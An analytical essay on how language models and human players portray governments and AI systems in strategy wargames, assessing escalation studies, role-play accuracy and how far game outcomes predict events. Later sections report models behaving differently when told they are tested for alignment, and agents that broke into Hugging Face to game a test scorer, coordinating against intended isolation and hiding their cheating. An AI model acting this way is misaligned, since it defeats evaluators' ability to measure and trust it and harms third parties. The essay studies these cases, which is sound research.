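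At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues put single questions to eight models and found nuclear use in under 2% of responses on escalation, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure is a share of games, each with many choices, while Jensen's are shares of single responses. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn, so each included about 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the pressure of a live opponent or the different models.

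Payne had no human players and invented both countries, so his games don't test how accurately the models portray their roles. He argues that such simulations are useful for analysing strategy only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. Nearly every game included nuclear use, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne says this record may be misleading because it contains so few severe crises. Even so, the mismatch means that the method needs strong independent support before anyone treats its results as a forecast.

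### What models do when they play particular countries

In a study of real countries by Jensen and colleagues, experts wrote 76 nuclear escalation scenarios without naming the state that had to decide. The researchers then inserted each of the nine nuclear-armed states in turn and asked the models what that state should do. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. The scenarios were otherwise identical, so the differences came from what the models associate with each country.

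Some of these differences may be accurate. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good player should take this into account. A quarter of a sample of responses for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But a declared policy doesn't prove what a government would do in a crisis, and a model trained on many alarming articles about North Korea might exaggerate that country's aggression. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences bias, because they had neither expert answers nor real decisions to compare the models' responses with.

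The result also depends on what researchers ask. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier test in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. That test covered foreign policy more broadly, including intervention and alliances. A model might consistently portray the United States as quick to intervene but slow to threaten nuclear war. This is only a guess, because the two tests also used different models.

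The models often gave a different answer when asked the same question again. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A designer who ran only one session could not tell whether the decision was typical.

The language of a prompt can also change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models an identical history of a crisis between two invented countries and changed only the language of the prompt. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A designer casting a model as Japan's prime minister can't tell from this result which language would bring the model closer to the real government.

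A Chinese model will not necessarily portray China's government more accurately than a Western one. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which describes a simulated dispute over Greenland, found that three Chinese models escalated in systematically different ways from five Western ones. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, however, GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and ERNIE least often, and all three are Chinese. A company's nationality therefore seems a poor guide to how its model will play, and neither study tested whether Chinese models portray China's government more accurately.

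### Flattened groups and fading personalities

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that language models can portray the typical member of a demographic group inaccurately and make the group's members too alike (*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, 2024). They compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. Their study concerns groups such as those defined by race or gender, so it is only indirect evidence about how models portray governments.

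Flattening would matter in a game because governments contain people who disagree. Suppose seven of ten senior officials would accept an AI treaty and three would reject it. If a model gives the majority's answer every time, it portrays the typical official correctly, but ten sessions would make the government look unanimous. A designer who treats an outcome's share of sessions as its probability, as Armstrong does, would forecast acceptance with near certainty, even though the real decision might depend on which three of the ten officials make it.

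Designers can try to restore the differences by giving each model a personality. For some Snow Globe games, Brennan and colleagues used public sources such as Wikipedia to build characters with the politics, leadership style and way of making decisions of past foreign leaders. They report that such characters can considerably change the course of a game. But the small model Mistral 7B often drifted towards negotiation even when this didn't suit its character. GPT-3.5 did so less, and larger models generally captured characters better.

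This result is more encouraging than the one with pacifists and sociopaths, but the set-ups differed. Lamparth and colleagues had one model write for a whole team, whereas Snow Globe can give each character its own instructions. Brennan and colleagues don't report testing whether a character made the same decisions as the historical leader.

In an April 2025 game, six people worked with AI assistants that had personalities such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Strategist. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but they were rating the information it gave them, not its portrayal of a leader.

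A model can also adopt a character's voice without deciding as the character would. In Payne's games, Gemini described its own bravado and unpredictability in words taken from Premier Beta's brief, but it was also erratic when it played President Alpha. An observer who read only the premier's speeches might rate that portrayal highly. To test whether a brief changes a model's decisions as well as its style, a designer can give the same model two opposite briefs in the same situation and compare its actions.

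### Whether models can predict real leaders

Researchers have tried a few times to reproduce real decisions. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a system called WarAgent replayed the First and Second World Wars with model players. A successful replay is hard to interpret, because models' training data includes a great deal about both wars. A model that has Germany invade Belgium in 1914 may be repeating what it learned in training. Green could disguise a conflict well enough that few students recognised it, but a model's training data probably includes accounts of the original, and the model may identify it from a few details.

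Votes in the US Congress provide a clearer standard. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) mentions a framework by Li and colleagues that uses models to predict how members will vote. It also warns that simulated politicians' answers change with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next, and lean progressive unless the model is given a character to follow. A high score on predicting votes would be little evidence that a model could forecast a crisis over Taiwan. Members of Congress vote often and usually with their party, so a prediction can rely on a long record, but there is no comparable record of Chinese leaders deciding whether to steal a rival's AI model.

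As of October 2026, no published study seems to have scored model players on government decisions made after the models' training ended. In-Q-Tel has connected Snow Globe to a database of 496 historical crises, which provides part of what such a study needs, but researchers would have to add crises too recent for the models to have read about. They should also ask the same models to predict each decision without playing a role, to check whether role-play is more accurate and so worth the extra expense.

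### When a model plays an AI system

People who play a superintelligent AI have to invent its behaviour. A language model in that role is at least an AI itself, so its choices might show how real AI systems would behave.

The best argument for having language models play AI systems is that models bring habits from their training into whatever role they play, as Payne's results suggest. A future system trained in a similar way may share some of those habits, which a human player given the same brief can only guess at. A model might also try strategies that human players have overlooked, and even one workable example would help someone designing safeguards.

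Games can reveal choices that a model's refusals hide. Several models in the experiment on language wouldn't answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but did choose when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. But if calling something a game changes whether a model will answer at all, its conduct in the game may be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

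*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's choices. Chupilkin asked 20 models to act as the leader of a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, as either low or high. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

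Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the largest drop, from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the greatest effect on 17 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian victims had the greatest effect on 12. This change happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success, not because they all gave more weight to civilians.

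Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and his sentence is more direct than anything a game would normally include. But a game also gives a model strong hints that nothing it does is real. Researchers can't simply subtract the effect of these hints, because a game might make a model more cautious if it resembles a safety test, or more reckless if it resembles fiction.

A role brief that tells a model to play a misaligned AI in 2029 already supplies the goal. The model can fill in the rest from novels, films and forecasts about AI takeovers, so its performance may show what people have written about such systems. A deployed model usually has a different task, along with tools, documents and instructions from the company using it. Jensen and colleagues warn that any of these can change a model's behaviour, and recommend testing each working system separately.

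Given these objections, a model's decision to betray its makers in a game shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of how often real systems would do so. The case for using models is stronger when the brief describes a situation and leaves the goals open, because the model's own habits then have more influence on the outcome. But those are the habits of a current model, and most of these games involve a far more capable AI.

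A direct test would give the same model the same choice inside and outside a game. In the game, the model plays an AI that discovers a flaw in its successor and can report it or hide it. Outside the game, the model finds an equivalent flaw while doing an ordinary programming job in a sealed test environment. It has the same two options, and nothing suggests that it is being tested. If the model hid the flaw in 40% of games and 2% of jobs, the game would greatly exaggerate the danger. If the rates were similar across many such choices, model players would be much better evidence of how current AI systems behave. No published AI strategy game seems to have included this comparison.

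## How much a game's outcome can prove, and how past games compare with events

Many people who design or study games deny that games predict anything. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University that is building an open archive of wargames, argues that games can't predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why an outcome came about. RAND takes a similar view of its AI exercises. Armstrong disagrees and argues that role-play can forecast what the parties will decide, at least in disputes between a few parties.

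Players need to portray actors accurately even in games that aren't meant to predict events. If the player representing China blockades Taiwan because he is about to lose the game, we learn why the session ended as it did but nothing about Beijing. An explanation applies to the real world only if the real actor would have similar reasons.

Designers who say their games don't predict events also tend to make predictions from them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game that is also useful for exploring plausible futures. Yet they draw forecasts from what players did, writing that one side's pursuit of the most advanced AI can reasonably be expected to provoke cyberattacks, and that governments may lose interest in AI safety after acting on it early.

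### What evidence each kind of game needs

Bartels's dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020), which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, distinguishes four kinds of game that can inform policy. The first two columns of the table give her categories, and the last column gives the evidence a reader should ask for before believing a game's result.

| Kind of game | Purpose | Evidence needed |
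|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop | Players who know the problem well, and a record of their reasoning |
| Alternative conditions | Learn how a change in circumstances affects decisions | Many sessions that differ in only one respect, with players assigned at random |
| Innovation | Find options that depart from the usual ones | A check outside the game that the option would work |
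| Evaluation | Judge players' actions against a standard | A standard fixed before play, and judges who apply it consistently |

Using a game to forecast requires a record of how often similar games correctly predicted similar decisions. Green's experiments provide one for disputes between a few parties, but nobody has compiled one for AI games.

Accurate portrayal matters more for some of these purposes than for others. A workable safeguard is useful even if the player who thought of it portrayed a minister poorly. A comparison between conditions can also be informative if the portrayals are equally inaccurate in both. For example, a designer might run ten sessions in which an AI treaty includes inspections and ten in which it doesn't. If every China player is too quick to break treaties, the difference between the two sets may still be informative. But it will mislead if Western players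 portraying Chinese leaders trust inspections more than those leaders would.

Such comparisons also need more sessions than most designers run. If the treaty survives in seven of ten sessions with inspections and three of ten without, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time even if inspections made no difference. If it survives in eight and two, the probability falls to about 2%.

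The question a game is designed to explore limits what it can establish. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce subjects for further analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. Intelligence Rising explores a very broad question, how AI might develop over a decade or more. Some questions don't suit games. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks warns that games can't credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and recommends combining them with modelling and exercises. Games also can't credibly predict whether an advanced AI system will be safe. In Intelligence Rising, dice usually settle that, so the share of games that end in catastrophe is no evidence about real AI systems.

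### Why a share of games is not a probability

In about a third of the most recent games of Intelligence Rising, China seized Taiwan's leading chip factories. This doesn't mean that an invasion has a one in three chance of happening, because the games aren't a random sample of possible futures. Every game used the starting resources, the rules for winning and the facilitator-introduced events that the designers had chosen.

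Suppose real companies would delay a dangerous AI system 30% of the time, but a game's rules reward speed so heavily that players delay only 5% of the time. A designer who ran 1,000 sessions would see about 50 delays and wrongly become very confident that companies delay about 5% of the time.

A game's result also depends on its scenario. If a race like the one in the game has a 40% chance of happening, and China really would seize the factories in a third of such races, the chance of a seizure arising this way is 0.4 × 1/3, or about 13%. A forecaster would then have to add the chance of an invasion that has nothing to do with AI.

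### The delay that no team chose

In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice. This looks like strong evidence, and its strength can be calculated.

We first assume that all 43 games reached this choice and were independent. If teams delay in a share p of such games, the chance of seeing no delays in 43 games is (1 − p)⁴³. For p = 10% that chance is about 1%, so a rate that high is hard to reconcile with the result. For p = 5% it is about 11%, which is quite possible. The chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/43), or about 7%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on p.

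The 7% applies only to games with these players, rules and facilitators. It isn't an upper bound on the chance that Google or OpenAI would delay, because the calculation doesn't account for how closely the players resembled the people who run those companies.

The bound is probably too low even for games, because it rises as the number of games that reached the choice falls. The facilitators made the offer in "almost all" games but didn't publish a count, and they completed a record form for only 17 games.

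| Games that reached the choice | 95% upper bound on the rate of delay |
|---|---|
| 43 | 7% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 17 | 16% |

The missing games may not be typical either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that players sometimes paused AI development before anyone reached the most advanced systems, and that such pauses often prevented a catastrophe. A group that paused early may never have faced the final choice. If so, the zero leaves out the most cautious groups.

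The games also weren't independent, because the same three people ran them all. If one of them habitually made deployment look like a good bet, all of his teams would have been more willing to go ahead.

A standard correction counts correlated games as a smaller number of independent ones. If three facilitators each ran about 14 games, and games with the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.1, the 43 games would count as 43 ÷ (1 + 13.3 × 0.1), or about 18, and the upper bound would be roughly 15%. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as fewer than six, and the bound would be about 41%. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it can't be estimated when every game has a result of zero.

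The zero does show that people who often cared about AI safety still went ahead under rules that rewarded speed. Bartels's second kind of game could test whether they did so because the session was about to end. The designers would tell half the groups that play would continue for two more turns after deployment, and see whether those groups delayed more often.

### How the game's patterns compare with events

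The games in the study ended in July 2024, so later events can test some of their patterns. The table shows how things stood on 7 October 2026.

| Pattern in the games | Events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet or Microsoft, and Tencent or Baidu, are the companies that matter most | OpenAI and Anthropic lead, and newer Chinese developers have overtaken the two in the game | Contradicted |
| AI companies urge governments to take safety seriously | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so | Borne out |
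| Governments react late to problems that AI causes | Washington agreed a voluntary accord with companies after a serious incident | Borne out in the United States |
| States steal AI secrets by hacking | No publicly confirmed theft of a leading model by a state, but a successful theft might stay secret | Untestable so far |
| The US and China seldom agree to limit AI, and break the agreements they make | The two countries have agreed to talk but not to limit AI | Seldom agreeing: borne out. Breaking agreements: untestable, as there are none |
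| No company delays its most advanced AI over safety | Companies have paused or shelved less advanced systems | Untestable so far |
| The side that is losing the race attacks the leader | Nobody is close enough to winning | Untestable so far |

The designers, not the players, chose the pattern that events contradicted. They included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. By September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI joint first in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi claims the lead among models that anyone can download, ahead of GLM and Kimi. All three come from Chinese companies that were not in the game.

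The game was more accurate about the speed of AI progress. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to shake players' assumptions, and later found to their "chagrin" that the faster pace was more accurate. Because the designers set that pace, its accuracy is evidence about the scenario, not about the players.

Real AI companies have urged governments to act, much as the players' companies did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI asked for binding national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The players' companies usually cut corners on safety while making these appeals, and outsiders can't easily tell whether real companies do the same.

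Governments also seem to have acted as players did. Players sometimes acted firmly on AI, then grew complacent and returned to the subject only after a "warning shot", and Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that governments might do the same. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company. In late September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). This sequence fits the warning but doesn't prove that the attack led to the accord.

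The US and China have made less progress. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries will hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither step restricts what anyone may build, so there is not yet a limit that either country could break.

### Real pauses and the delay that never happened in the games

In 2026 real companies did hold back AI over safety. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended some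 riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

These decisions contradict the broad claim that AI companies never delay for safety. The pattern in the games could still hold, because it concerns AI that changes society as deeply as farming did, and no company has such a system to delay. The time scales also differ, so a two-week pause would count as no delay in a game with two-year turns.

However, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Players running the game's companies also had to consider that a rival could deploy first if they waited. If a company builds the most advanced kind of AI while a rival is close behind, this policy makes the players' behaviour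 more plausible than the pauses alone would suggest.

### The limits of scoring with hindsight

All of these verdicts were made with hindsight. The patterns were written down before the events of 2026, but nobody had decided in advance which ones to score or what would count as success. "Governments react late" is so vague that it would look true in almost any year. Another scorer could choose different patterns from the same study and reach a better or worse result.

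Some of the successes would also have been easy to predict without a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that international relations experts would expect many of their patterns. Suppose a game would show governments reacting late 95% of the time if its players were accurate, and 85% of the time if they were inaccurate. For someone who initially thought the two equally likely, a game that correctly showed governments reacting late should raise the estimated chance that the players were accurate from 50% to only 53% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85)).

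Scoring a list of patterns also doesn't show what the list leaves out. AI agents that a company was testing carried out the July attack, one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. The study's twelve groups of recurring patterns include hacking by governments and by companies, but not hacking that AI systems start on their own.

### What real AI agents wanted

The July attack also allows a first comparison between how people portray AI systems and how real ones behave. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

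The outside investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it into passing them. Many had been given tasks they could not complete honestly. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

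The real agents harmed another company for the sake of a test score, with no apparent plan to take over anything. People who play an AI in a strategy game usually receive grander goals, such as survival or power. The closest match to the real agents is an AI that habitually gamed its training rewards in one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise.

The games' organisers assumed that copies of an AI would work together smoothly, and the attack gives some support to that assumption. Some agents gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own task. But one agent that was assigning work to others wrote that there was too much duplicated effort.

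A week of agent activity in July can't show what goals a superintelligent AI would have. Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning, which may have been incomplete. They analysed more than a thousand long transcripts using AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and most of the activity came from a single unreleased model. The findings still show that an AI can do serious damage without being hostile to anyone, and game designers could add an AI like this to their dice tables.

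They also show that observers can easily misread a motive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. The outside investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn about the scorer. Anyone rating a player's portrayal in August would have judged it against the wrong motive. METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones. If the companies publish the results, game designers will be able to use them when they write a brief for an AI, instead of relying only on novels and intuition.

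### The Vietnam bombing games

In the 1960s, American officials used games to test whether bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the war in the South. Armstrong, relying on the journalist David Halberstam, counts these games as a success for role-play. By his account, they showed that limited bombing would fail, unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and not bombing was better than either. President Johnson chose limited bombing, which failed.

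The best-known games are the Sigma series, which the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran. The Hoover Institution's archive record of the first 1964 game describes three teams of about 15 people from government, the armed forces and intelligence, who played two moves between 6 and 9 April. The facilitators decided the results by judgement rather than fixed rules. According to War on the Rocks, the game's director concluded that North Vietnam could probably absorb any damage from South Vietnamese air and commando raids and still keep up the pressure. The strategy would need strong support from Congress and the American public, according to the game's report.

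*1964 U.S. WAR GAME AN ACCURATE FORECAST OF FAILURE IN VIETNAM* (Kempster, Los Angeles Times, 1985) reports an official's account of a game he ran in late summer 1964. The public learned of the game two decades later, when he described it in an article. It was part of a study by officials from the State and Defense departments, the CIA and other agencies, who wanted to test the theory that Hanoi would give in to avoid losing its industry. Sustained bombing began a few months after the game, and Saigon fell to the North in 1975.

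The players' central forecast, that Hanoi would keep fighting, was therefore right. The people playing Hanoi were presumably Americans, so the result is encouraging for anyone who worries about Western players in Chinese roles.

But the officials in the second study had doubted the theory from the start, so they might have made the same forecast without playing. Only a comparison with their unaided judgement, like the one Green made in his experiments, could show what the game added. The games also didn't settle the debate over the theory. In 1966, with the bombing well under way, the American team and the facilitators were still arguing about when it might bring Hanoi to negotiate, according to War on the Rocks.

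Whether the bombing failed also depends on its purpose. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee later published a study with separate sections on cutting off supplies, punishing the North, breaking Hanoi's will and helping negotiations. The games bear most directly on Hanoi's will, and a correct forecast about that doesn't show that the players would have predicted the other effects correctly.

The Hoover Institution claims that the Sigma games accurately predicted the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land marines at Da Nang. If so, the players portrayed the United States well. But they included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. People with access to the government's plans could get such dates right without any special skill at role-play, so the match is little evidence of how well they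 understood Hanoi.

### Remembering only the games that came true

The Vietnam games are famous because they were right and, as the Hoover Institution notes, seem to have had little influence on policy. Pandemic exercises have a similar reputation. Dougherty writes in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that several held before Covid-19 "eerily predicted" both the events and the problems governments faced. Games that forecast a war that never came are rarely written about twenty years later, so the famous games don't show how often games are right.

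This makes the famous cases poor evidence of how often games are right. If officials ran 100 games and each had a 10% chance of resembling later events by luck, about ten would seem to have predicted them. A reader who heard only about those ten would think games never fail. Long games make such matches easier to find, because each contains dozens of moves and a writer can pick out the two or three that came true. Accounts that describe the same game, as those about Vietnam may, shouldn't count as separate successes.

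Hoover's archive could help, because it preserves games regardless of what happened afterwards. Researchers could record the players' decisions in every game that portrayed a real country, then check them against what actually happened and count both failures and successes. The archive will still lack games that remain secret or that nobody thought worth keeping.

Even a complete count would underrate some games, because leaders who heed a game's warning can prevent the event it predicted. If AI companies tighten their security because players portraying China keep stealing their models in games, and no real theft follows, the players will appear to have been wrong about Beijing.
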